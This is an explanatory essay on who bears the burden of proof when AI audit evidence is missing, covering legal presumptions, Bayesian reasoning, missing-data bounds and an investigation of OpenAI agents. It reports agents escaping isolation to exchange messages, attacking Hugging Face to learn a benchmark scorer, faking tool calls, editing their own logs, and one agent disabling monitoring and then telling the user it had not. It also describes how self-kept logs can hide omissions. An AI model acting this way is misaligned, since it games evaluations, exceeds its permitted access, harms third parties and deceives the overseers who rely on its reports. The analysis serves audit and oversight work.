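# Who bears the burden of proof when AI audit evidence is missing

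## What burdens of proof are and how AI records go missing

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the evidence on a question is missing or too weak to decide it. Courts developed the idea, but anyone who examines an AI system from outside needs some version of it. Audit evidence is any record or test result that an outsider relies on to judge a claim about an AI system or its developer. The company under examination holds most of this evidence, which is often incomplete.

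Suppose a developer claims that its agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, never sent customer data outside the company during a trial of 10,000 runs. An evaluator asks for the transcript of every run and receives 9,000, none of which shows a breach. The developer says the other 1,000 were lost when engineers moved the files to new storage. If the evaluator rejects the claim, an honest developer may be penalized for an accident. If the evaluator accepts it, customers bear the risk that a breach happened in one of the runs without a transcript. Who should bear the consequences of the missing transcripts?

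The numbers are invented, but the situation is not unusual. In the summer of 2026, two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the relevant agent activity.

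### The legal vocabulary

The New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* reproduces a dictionary definition that covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. A developer bears this burden if a rule requires it to supply transcripts before anyone considers its claim. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. If the developer bears this burden, its claim fails when 9,000 clean transcripts leave the evaluator unsure.

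A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how sure the evaluator has to be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same 9,000 transcripts could meet the civil standard but not the criminal one.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that stands until the other side brings enough evidence against it. Proof that someone posted a letter, for instance, lets a court presume that it arrived. Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the American federal rule, requires the party against whom a presumption is directed to produce evidence to rebut it, but leaves the burden of persuasion on the party who had it originally. An AI regulator could similarly presume that a run without a transcript broke the rules, and let the developer rebut that with network records.

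An adverse inference is a conclusion that a missing record would have hurt the party responsible for it. According to USLegal's *Adverse-Inference Rule Law and Legal Definition*, it applies only when a party controls relevant evidence and fails to produce it, on the theory that the party is hiding something. On that reasoning, the inference applies to a developer that refuses to hand over the 1,000 transcripts on its servers, but not to one that lost them when its disks failed.

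### Why some default always applies

Anyone who has to reach a decision must place the burden of persuasion somewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) began as a dispute over a disabled boy's schooling in Maryland. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the school district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

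AI regulators are in a similar position. If a developer must show that a system is safe before releasing it, 1,000 missing transcripts can hold up the release. If the developer may release the system unless the regulator shows a danger, the same gap lets the release go ahead. A regulator who notices the gap and does nothing has therefore decided against the developer under the first rule and in its favour under the second.

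The Supreme Court thought little was at stake because "very few cases" would be so evenly balanced. That may well be right for school hearings, where both sides can call witnesses and read the child's file. It seems less likely to hold for AI audits, because missing records are one reason cases end up evenly balanced, and the party that keeps the records can affect how many go missing.

The Court left the burden on the party seeking relief, which is the ordinary American rule. The parents' best argument was that no one should have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The Court replied that this principle has many qualifications, and that the statute already gave parents access to school records and a right to an independent evaluation. An AI evaluator without comparable rights would have a stronger argument for shifting the burden than the parents had.

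People injured by an AI system also usually start at a disadvantage. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the claimant ordinarily has to prove a defect or fault and that it caused the damage. The remedies it collects from other scholars include reversing the burden of proof and creating rebuttable presumptions. Its own case studies, on cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, assume that the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs, yet proof remains difficult even then. A claimant can receive all the records and still lose, so a duty to produce them cannot replace a decision about who bears the burden of persuasion.

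### What the evidence is and who holds it

AI audit evidence comes in roughly five kinds. A log is an automatic record of what a system did and when. A transcript is the full record of one run, including its inputs, outputs, actions and sometimes its reasoning trace. A reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or acts. Design and test documentation covers how the developer built the system and how it performed in trials. Access to the model lets an examiner produce new evidence by running it.

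Logs and documentation are in some respects poor substitutes for one another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that registers an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that appears nowhere in the relevant records, compliance is undecidable, however many events the log contains. Documentation has a different weakness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a configuration file can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did.

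Control of the evidence depends on who runs the AI system. A developer that operates its own model holds nearly all of it. When another company deploys the model, that company may keep the logs and approvals while the developer keeps the model and the training data, so the party being examined may not be the one that lost the record. Who can write a record matters as much as who holds it. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's agent writes its own log, a separate server records which actions a person approved, and the mail gateway records outgoing mail. The firm owns all three records, but the agent and the team running it can write only the first.

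Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied litigation over AI and older automated systems and identified seven asymmetries between the companies and their challengers:

1. the model, including its weights (the numbers that training fixes) and the ability to query it;
2. data, from the training text to the benchmarks;
3. documentation of design decisions;
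4. post-deployment information, meaning logs and other traces of use;
5. expertise;
6. compute, the processing power that testing requires;
7. infrastructure, the internal tools that make analysis practical.

An examiner can ask for a model, a dataset, a document or a log, but turning these into proof takes expertise, compute and infrastructure, which debates about access tend to neglect. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model), which OpenAI supplied, on analysing the material. Even so, they could not query the main model involved. METR's list of what outside investigators need includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

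Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in how challengers get access to evidence. The challenger needs information that the company holds to justify a request, but the company need not disclose anything until the request is justified. They also note that one kind of access can often substitute for another. For example, a publisher may want to test whether older models reproduce its articles but find that the developer has retired them. A search of the training data might answer the same question. An examiner should probably look for such a substitute before concluding that a missing record leaves a question unanswered.

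### How records go missing

AI audit records can be missing for at least seven reasons, which differ in how much the developer controlled the outcome and in what an outsider can see.

| Cause | Example | Developer's control | What an outsider can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never created | The log has no field for an email's recipient | Full, through the design of the logging | A missing field is visible; a missing event is not, unless another record shows it |
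| Expired | A retention policy removes files after a day | Mostly full, within privacy law | Whether a policy existed and whether the dates fit it |
| Lost by accident | A storage migration wipes an hour of entries | Partial, through backups and care | That the files are gone, but seldom why |
| Withheld | The developer cites trade secrets or users' privacy | Full, unless the law forbids disclosure | That someone is refusing, but not what the record contains |
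| Redacted | The developer removes passages before sharing | Full, with the same exception | Marked cuts are visible; unmarked ones may not be |
| Destroyed | Staff delete files they had a duty to keep | Full | Little, unless the deletion left a trace of its own |
| Altered | A person or an agent changes an entry | Full over staff, partial over agents | Later edits to a sealed record, but not entries that were false from the start |

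Accidental loss and deliberate destruction are the hardest causes to tell apart. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, the publishers' lawyers searched training data on machines that OpenAI had provided, and their programs and results disappeared from one of them. Cen and colleagues report that the newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. Either explanation could account for the empty disk.

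Expiry is often more innocent. The same study mentions a Canadian visa-processing tool whose spreadsheets lasted only a day, so an applicant who challenged a refusal could not inspect them. A short retention period may reflect a real duty to limit personal data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of AI audits, acknowledges that stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer, and recommends tamper-proofing only the records on which a conclusion depends. An outsider can usefully check whether the retention policy predated the dispute and whether the developer knew that someone would need the files.

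An outsider may have little more than the developer's word that records are unredacted. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Records can also be altered without the developer's staff being involved. About 7% of those transcripts contained tool calls that the agents themselves had faked, in what appeared to be small tests.

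The first row of the table contains the most awkward problem. Nian and colleagues note that a measure of how much of a run the record covers cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for when each phase begins and ends. Zhao proves the difficulty with two possible histories of the same month. In one, an agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, but the claim "every email had approval" is true only in the first. Any rule that uses only this log and never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable" in both cases.

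Cryptography does not reveal entries that were left out of a log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains (in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it) and digital signatures. The last three protect only entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over the log that an agent's own software kept flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. To find an omission, an outsider needs records from a second writer that the audited party does not control.

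A company has little reason to invent violations, so its own log can be good evidence against it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore goes somewhat too far in concluding that an audit built on self-reported logs is "a narrative, not evidence". In Zhao's scheme, which reflects this, one authenticated violation contradicts a claim even if other records are missing, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every relevant action. The lack of breaches in the 9,000 transcripts therefore doesn't settle the matter, although a single breach would have.

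### Three responses to a gap

An examiner who has established what is missing can fail the system, decline to give an opinion, or penalise the failure to keep records. People often confuse these responses, although each addresses a different issue.

An evaluator who fails the system is judging its behaviour. Under an absence-as-failure rule, which scores required but missing evidence as a failed test, the evaluator would count all 1,000 lost runs as breaches. An evaluator who declines an opinion is commenting on the evidence, and reports on the 9,000 runs without giving a view on the claim as a whole. Financial auditors use the term "scope limitation" for an obstacle that keeps them from the evidence they need. A penalty concerns the developer's conduct. It could be a fine, or stricter logging as a condition of the next trial, and it would leave open whether the agent leaked data.

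In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows no approval, and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because an approval missing from the record "may not be" missing from the world. Reporting a violation would be an error, but the auditor still reports the lost log as a separate finding of failed record-keeping.

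Courts can also punish evidence tampering without inferring what the lost evidence contained. Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, argued that judges should sanction tampering themselves instead of inviting juries to draw such inferences. One sanction Nance lists is a separate monetary award, which leaves the disputed fact undecided. Another is issue preclusion, which treats a question as settled against the offender. This produces the same result as an adverse inference, but as a punishment, without claiming that anyone has learned what the record contained. Similarly, a regulator that wanted to fail a system over deleted logs could say openly that it was punishing the deletion.

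Declining to give an opinion usually describes the evidence accurately, but its effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer needs a favourable opinion to release the agent, a verdict of "undecidable" blocks the release just as a failing grade would, but if the developer may release it unless someone proves a violation, the same verdict works as a pass. Zhao's method ends with the verdict and leaves readers to discuss who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence.

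## What can be inferred from a missing record

An evaluator who cannot decide whether a claim is true may still have learned something about how likely it is. A missing record is informative if such records go missing more often, or less often, for unsafe systems than for safe ones. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

P(missing given unsafe) / P(missing given safe)

A ratio above 1 makes it more probable that the system is unsafe, and a ratio of 1 leaves that probability unchanged. The ratio can also be below 1, for example if the most careful developers delete customers' data soonest.

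### Working with the likelihood ratio

Suppose that before asking for any records, an evaluator gives a system a 10% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9. Records go missing for 60% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones, so they are three times as likely to be missing if the system is unsafe. If the evaluator finds that the records are missing, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, says to multiply the odds by this ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If records went missing for only 25% of unsafe systems, the ratio would be 1.25 and the probability would rise only to about 12%.

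The figures are invented, but they could arise as follows. Suppose accidents destroy 20% of all records, whatever they contain. If developers of unsafe systems also discard half of the records that survive, 60% of their records go missing. If they discard one in sixteen of the surviving records, 25% go missing. The conclusion therefore depends on how often developers of unsafe systems discard records, which an evaluator will seldom know.

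The inference also depends on how often records are lost by accident. If accidents destroyed only 2% of records and developers of unsafe systems still discarded half of the rest, the ratio would be about 25 and the probability would rise to 74%. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), a psychology paper, derives from Bayesian reasoning that the less probable an absence was, the more it should stand out. A gap is thus more suspicious at a company with good backups than at one that loses files every week. This inference is correct, but it is awkward to use as a policy because it gives the careless company the benefit of the doubt. A separate penalty for bad record-keeping would reduce that advantage.

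The philosophers Eva and Hartmann point out that standard Bayesian theory has no canonical way to update on the absence of relevant evidence. In an audit, the evaluator can get around this fairly simply by treating the failure to receive a requested record as an observation, which has a probability under each hypothesis.

If a missing record raises the probability that a system is unsafe, receiving the record must lower it. In the first example, 40% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones come with their records, so receiving the records lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%, even before anyone reads them. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": a test that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. An evaluator who marks developers down for missing records but gives no credit for complete ones will overestimate the danger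 on average.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can refer to two different situations: an examiner reads a log and finds no violation, or the examiner has no log to read. Strevens was replying to the philosopher Elliott Sober, whose example was an expedition looking for the fossil of a creature intermediate between two species. If the team digs as planned and finds nothing, that counts to some degree against the creature's existence, but the team learns nothing about whether the creature existed if its truck breaks down on the way to the site.

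A missing log doesn't support the claim that nothing happened. If a developer kept no logs of 1,000 runs, saying that "no log shows a breach" is not evidence of safety, because there were no logs to search. But a missing log can still be informative if someone had a reason to make it go missing. The likelihood ratio accounts for this by comparing how probable the gap would be if a breach had occurred with how probable it would be if none had.

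Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out when an unsuccessful search counts as evidence against a hypothesis. The searcher must not already be certain of the answer, the evidence must be more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the searcher must take account of everything else that is known. In Stephens's example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow at a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks, since the snow would then look the same either way.

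If an agent leaves breaches out of its own log, the lack of a recorded breach is not evidence that none occurred. Suppose that an agent committed either one breach or none in 10,000 runs, and that 1,000 logs are missing and the other 9,000 are clean. If the logs vanished at random, a breach would have had a 10% chance of being among the missing runs. The 9,000 clean logs are then ten times as likely if there was no breach as if there was one, which is fairly strong evidence that there was none. If the agent would have switched off logging before a breach, the remaining logs would be clean in either case, so they are not evidence of whether one occurred. *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* uses the term "epistemic coverage" for the condition a source must meet to support an inference from a missing record. A source meets it if, for a high proportion of the relevant facts, someone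 relying on the source has evidence of the fact if and only if the fact is true. In AI audits, coverage usually means the share of activity that the records capture. A share of 90% supports the inference that no breach occurred only if breaches are about as likely to be captured as everything else.

A missing record can also be incriminating, as a small change to Stephens's story shows. If the friend uses a broom that leaves obvious marks, swept snow tells the owner nothing when the friend sweeps every morning, but it is as good as a paw print when the friend sweeps only after a bear has visited. A retention policy that deletes every file after thirty days is like the daily sweeping and has a ratio close to 1. Deletions that began the day after an incident are much more like sweeping after a bear's visit.

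According to Strevens, Sober thought the slogan should be read to mean that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly described the textbook examples of arguing from ignorance as weak rather than unsound. Strevens thinks the trouble is that nobody can agree on how strong the evidence is. Finding a creature's fossil settles that it existed. How strongly a failed search counts against its existence depends on how the creature lived, how easily it fossilised and where the team dug, and scientists will put different probabilities on all of these. They may agree that the failure is evidence against the creature's existence and still have no idea whether to give up or keep digging.

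How strongly a missing record suggests that a system is unsafe depends on the ratio of P(missing given unsafe) to P(missing given safe). An evaluator can estimate P(missing given safe) by checking how often the company loses files that nobody had a reason to hide. If a storage migration wiped 10% of the test logs and 10% of the meeting-room bookings, an accident looks likely. P(missing given unsafe) is much harder to estimate, because there are few systems that everyone agrees were unsafe, and cases of successful concealment never enter the statistics.

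A missing record can be useful even if no one can quantify its weight as evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer studied a case from paleogeology in which researchers argue from absent evidence even though they didn't much expect to find any. Brewer argues that these arguments give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. For an AI evaluator, these would include whether the disk really failed, whether logging was on at the time, and who had permission to delete files, all of which are easier to check than the developer's motives.

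The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguishes presumptions from inferences of this kind. *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (2008) gives the example of a hiker lost for a week in mountains where nobody has ever survived that long. The lack of any sign of life is then arguably evidence of death. Someone who disappears from a house in a city, however, may well be alive five years later, so a court that declares the person dead is applying a rule because the evidence is insufficient. A regulator who treats a missing log as a failed test could be drawing an inference or applying a presumption. It is an inference if the regulator's reason is that such logs are very rarely lost innocently, and the regulator should then be able to defend the likelihood ratio. Treating the log as a failed test because a decision cannot wait is a presumption, which the regulator should defend by its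 consequences.

### Three ways for data to be missing

The likelihood ratio treats a system as either safe or unsafe, but evaluators often need to know how frequently something goes wrong. Suppose an agent must not open files outside its project folder, and a regulator will tolerate violations in up to 0.5% of runs. The agent completes 10,000 runs, but only 9,000 have logs, which show nine violations, a rate of 0.1%. The evaluator must then work out what can be said about all 10,000 runs.

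What can be inferred depends on why the other 1,000 logs are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the usual classification of missing data in 1976, and the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) defines its three categories plainly.

Data are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to any of the variables in the study. For example, a disk failure might wipe one log in ten, regardless of what the agent was doing. The surviving logs are then in effect a random sample, and the best estimate of the violation rate in the missing runs is the same 0.1%, or about one violation. The National Research Council considers this assumption unrealistically strong in most clinical trials, and it probably is in most AI audits too.

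Data are "missing at random", a confusing name, if their absence may depend on things the evaluator can observe but, after accounting for those, does not depend on the missing values themselves. Suppose the logging software often drops files from runs longer than an hour, and billing records show how long every run lasted. All 8,000 short runs have logs, which show one violation. Only 1,000 of the 2,000 long runs have logs, which show eight violations. If the loss of files from long runs did not depend on what the agent did, the evaluator can apply the 0.8% violation rate in the surviving long-run logs to the missing ones. This adds about eight violations, for an overall rate of 0.17%, well above the 0.1% in the surviving logs.

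Data are "missing not at random" if their absence depends on the missing values. This happens when an agent switches off logging before it opens a forbidden file, or when an engineer deletes runs with embarrassing results. Jiang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that the quantity of interest then generally cannot be determined from the data. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 logs are missing, the 9,000 surviving logs would look the same whether the missing ones contained eight violations or 800.

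The stated cause of a loss doesn't always show which category applies. The National Research Council gives the example of patients who leave a trial because they move house. If the move has nothing to do with their health, analysts can treat the data as missing at random, but a patient who moves in with a parent to be cared for has probably become sicker. A "storage migration" could also be a routine job that affected every file or one in which somebody chose what to copy.

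### How bad the missing runs could be

An evaluator can still bound the violation rate without assuming anything about the missing runs. If all 1,000 were clean, there were nine violations in 10,000 runs, or 0.09%, and if each contained a violation, there were 1,009, or 10.09%. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, credits such worst-case bounds to the economist Charles Manski, who in 1990 replaced unobserved outcomes with their lowest and highest possible values.

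The bounds are ten percentage points apart because ten percent of the logs are missing. A bigger trial with the same share of logs missing would not narrow the gap. With 100,000 runs, 10,000 missing logs and 90 observed violations, the bounds are again 0.09% and 10.09%. The interactive tutorial *Partial Identification* demonstrates this for causal estimates, where the width stays the same as the sample grows from 100 to 5,000. People tend to expect a large sample to make up for bad data, so an examiner should be wary of a developer who answers a question about missing logs by citing the millions of runs that were logged.

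Jiang and Ding say that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative. That is true here, since the lower bound is far below the 0.5% limit and the upper bound is twenty times the limit. The bounds can be informative when few logs are missing. If only 40 logs had been missing and the rest showed nine violations, the upper bound would have been 0.49%, and the developer would have passed without anyone having to trust its account of the loss.

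A rule that counts missing runs as failures uses the upper bound, here 10.09%, as the score. That figure is correct as a ceiling but hard to believe as an estimate, because the missing runs would have to fail a thousand times as often as the others. A tipping-point calculation is usually more helpful. It works backwards from the limit to find how often the missing runs would have to fail to change the result.

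| Assumption about the 1,000 missing runs | Violations among them | Rate over all 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All were clean | 0 | 0.09% |
| They resembled the logged runs as a whole | 1 | 0.10% |
| They resembled the logged long runs | 8 | 0.17% |
| They were just bad enough to reach the limit | 41 | 0.50% |
| All contained a violation | 1,000 | 10.09% |

The limit allows 50 violations in 10,000 runs. Nine are known, so the missing runs would have to contain another 41 to reach it. That is a rate of 4.1%, about 41 times the rate in the surviving logs. A difference that large is very hard to believe if a failed disk wiped the missing logs, but quite possible if the agent could switch off its own logging.

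The multiple also depends on which logged runs the evaluator compares the missing runs with. If the missing runs were all long, the right comparison is the 0.8% rate in the logged long runs, and the missing runs need to be only about five times worse to reach the limit. A developer who quotes the factor of 41 in that case makes the result look much safer than it is.

### Recovering a sample of the gap

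The inferences discussed so far require choosing between weak assumptions that settle little and strong ones that few people will accept. Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He adds that better data can ease the dilemma, and in an audit a small amount of the right data helps a lot.

Suppose the evaluator picks 100 of the 1,000 missing runs at random, and the developer restores their logs from backups or reconstructs them from the records of services the agent used. None contains a violation. When n trials produce no events, the upper 95% confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Here the bound is 3/100, or 3%, so at most about 30 of the 1,000 missing runs are likely to contain violations. Adding the nine already known gives 39, or roughly 0.4% of all runs. The upper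 figure has fallen from 10.09% to below the limit, although 900 logs are still missing. A sample of 75 clean runs would also have been just enough to bring it below the limit.

The calculation treats the 100 runs as independent draws from an endless supply, although they come from a batch of 1,000. An exact calculation gives 28 possible violations instead of 30, so the approximation errs slightly on the side of caution. The result holds with 95% confidence, whereas the worst-case bounds are certain. A regulator who wants more confidence needs a larger sample.

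Choosing the logs at random matters more than either of these. If the developer chooses which logs to restore, or restores the 100 that are easiest to find, the rule of three no longer applies. The rule also does not apply if the evaluator chooses 100 at random but the developer can recover only 80, because the missing 20 may be the ones with violations. The restored logs must also be accurate and detailed enough to show a violation. The figure describes these 10,000 runs and may not hold for later ones, in which the agent may have other tasks.

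Sampling works for claims about rates, but it does little to support a claim that an agent never did something. If 100 runs sampled from 1,000 are all clean, there could still be a couple of dozen breaches among the other 900. If a single breach would be a disaster, the evaluator needs all of the missing records or some other evidence that covers every run.

### How sure an evaluator needs to be

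Even an exact probability does not tell the evaluator whether to approve a system. That also depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, C1 the cost of refusing a safe system and C2 the cost of approving an unsafe one. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and approving has an expected cost of p × C2. Refusal is therefore the cheaper choice when

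p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If approving an unsafe system is four times as bad as refusing a safe one, the threshold for refusal is a 20% probability that the system is unsafe. In the two examples with a 10% prior, the likelihood ratio of 3 raised that probability to 25%, so the evaluator refuses, while the ratio of 1.25 raised it only to about 12%, so the evaluator approves despite the missing record. With this prior and threshold, a missing record changes the decision only if its likelihood ratio is above 2.25.

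In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) reaches the same kind of rule for licensing and other decisions about future conduct. Refusing a harmless activity loses the benefit it would have produced, while permitting a harmful one causes its harm, less any benefit that came with it. Giving both errors equal weight yields the civil courts' standard of more likely than not, under which both example systems would be approved. Kaplow sees no reason to expect equal weights except by coincidence. For example, an examiner should need stronger evidence that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous materials than before issuing an ordinary licence.

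For some AI systems the threshold could be very low. If approving an unsafe system were twenty times as bad as refusing a safe one, the threshold would be just under 5%. A system with a 10% prior probability of being unsafe would fail before anyone asked for its records. Handing them over would not be enough for it to pass, because that alone lowers the probability only to a little over 5%, and the contents of the records would have to lower it further.

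The rule is harder to apply outside an example with invented numbers, because real evaluators know neither the prior nor the likelihood ratio and may disagree about the costs. Kaplow insists that priors matter a great deal in licensing and that leaving them out because they make us queasy would be harmful, just as it would be for a doctor to ignore how common a disease is. That is right in principle, but a doctor can look up thousands of earlier patients, while an AI evaluator may have only a handful of comparable systems, most of them built differently.

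Often, though, a rough range is enough. With a threshold of 20%, a ratio of 3 leads to refusal for any prior above about 8%, while a ratio of 1.25 requires a prior above about 17%. Evaluators with priors between 8% and 16% would therefore agree on both examples. Strevens's view that agreeing on which way the evidence points is worthless without agreeing on how strong it is therefore seems too pessimistic for audits. At a 10% prior, the parties need to agree only on whether the ratio is above or below 2.25. The ratio is almost certainly below 2.25 if the file was deleted on a fixed schedule, and probably above it if the file was deleted after the evaluator asked for it.

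The cases in between are hard to decide. If the logs were lost in a storage migration that nobody can reconstruct, reasonable people might put the ratio anywhere from 1 to 5, which gives a probability between 10% and 36%. The threshold falls inside that range, so the rule cannot be used to decide the case.

The best response is usually to look for more evidence. For example, the missing logs might already have raised to 25% the probability that the agent with the 0.5% limit is unsafe, meaning that its violation rate is at or above that limit. A random sample of 100 missing runs would contain no violations only about 1% of the time if there were 41 among the missing runs, but 90% of the time if there were just one. A clean sample would therefore lower the probability from 25% to below 1%, and the parties could stop arguing about why the logs disappeared.

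If no sample is available, someone has to choose a default, and that default decides the case when the probability could be anywhere from 10% to 36%. In Kaplow's simple model, the default hardly matters because it decides only exact ties.

Walton describes how people often err on the side of safety when they lack evidence. A pilot with no evidence of further turbulence still tells the passengers to fasten their seat belts. Walton argues that this may be right even if turbulence is so unlikely that a cost-benefit analysis would favour saying nothing. The example may not need so strong a conclusion. Fastening a belt takes almost no effort and an injury can be serious, so the error-cost rule would set a very low threshold, which the pilot would probably meet. Without weighing the consequences of each error, the mere possibility of error would justify refusing every system, since no set of records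 is ever complete. Refusing a system also usually has worse consequences than fastening a seat belt. A hospital that cannot use a safe diagnostic tool may lose patients while the developer looks for the missing logs.

The error-cost rule also treats the developer's behaviour as fixed. Kaplow discusses mixed cases, in which the prospect of refusal influences what people do beforehand, and concludes that the threshold should reflect those effects as well. Refusing systems over missing logs gives developers a reason to keep better logs, and possibly to be more selective about what they record. It may also discourage some developers from building useful systems at all. A threshold based only on the system under review omits these effects, which could justify either a stricter or a more lenient rule.

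## How investigators measure what is missing from AI logs

The calculations so far assumed that the evaluator knew there had been 10,000 runs, so 9,000 transcripts meant that 1,000 were missing. An investigator who arrives after an incident often has records but doesn't know how many runs there were, and has to find that total some other way to estimate coverage.

### Ways to estimate a gap

The most informative method is usually to trace entries in one record back to their source in another. Suppose an agent's emails pass through a mail gateway that keeps its own log. An investigator picks 100 emails at random from that log and looks in the agent's transcripts for the step that sent each one. If the investigator finds 93 of those steps, the transcripts capture about 93% of the emails. Sampling from the transcripts and checking the gateway log would not reveal the gap, because an email whose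 transcript is missing could not be sampled.

The estimate covers only actions that leave a trace at the gateway, so the investigator learns little from it about files the agent read or deleted. It also understates coverage if the searcher overlooks a step that is in the transcript.

Gaps in sequence numbers are easier to check. If a log runs from entry 1 to entry 500 and has no entry 212, an entry has probably disappeared, although the software may have skipped a number. Numbering doesn't reveal entries missing from the end unless someone recorded the total, and it doesn't help if the person who removed an entry could renumber the rest. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had shared files by splitting them into numbered pieces. Of the 5,855 files they identified, 1,366 appeared to be incomplete or corrupted. Someone may have deleted a missing piece, or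 the agent may have stopped before posting it.

An independent copy can show that a record is missing and restore its contents, as long as whoever damaged the original could not reach the copy. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often edited log files inside their own test environments, but OpenAI recorded their transcripts separately, so the edits did not change what investigators read. Hugging Face also used its own records to count roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. However, a victim's records cover only what reached its systems and contain none of the agents' reasoning.

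Recovering a random sample of the missing records helps establish what they contained, and can also test data that an investigator has reconstructed. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To check this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and tried to predict them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered periods where other known times were close by, which made prediction easier.

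As a further check, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators had estimated ten of those times, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This supports the method in general, but if one estimate in a hundred were badly wrong, a random check of ten would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

If no second record exists, the investigator may have to ask the company for a written attestation. The company usually has an interest in the answer, and others may be unable to check it. A specific attestation is still useful because later evidence could prove it false. An AI agent's account of its own actions deserves less weight than a company's signed statement. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case in which an agent removed a monitoring tool and then told the user it had not.

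### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. OpenAI connected the activity with the break-in on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

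On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. The agreement listed seven questions, six of them similar to ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, from June 26 to July 13. This excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training.

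For the first eleven of those eighteen days, the investigators had almost no records. On July 6, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages on the old one. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch. OpenAI attested that the investigators were not missing any critical steps from the days in between. The attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet, so OpenAI is unlikely to have wiped the server to hide it. Still, the account of how the agents behaved in those eleven days depends heavily on OpenAI's word.

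### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts and, after asking for more, another 200 or so. OpenAI had assembled this set of about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, which is a sensible way to find some of the culprits but a poor way to count them.

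On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set of data. They also offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limitations. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting the rest would take substantially more time.

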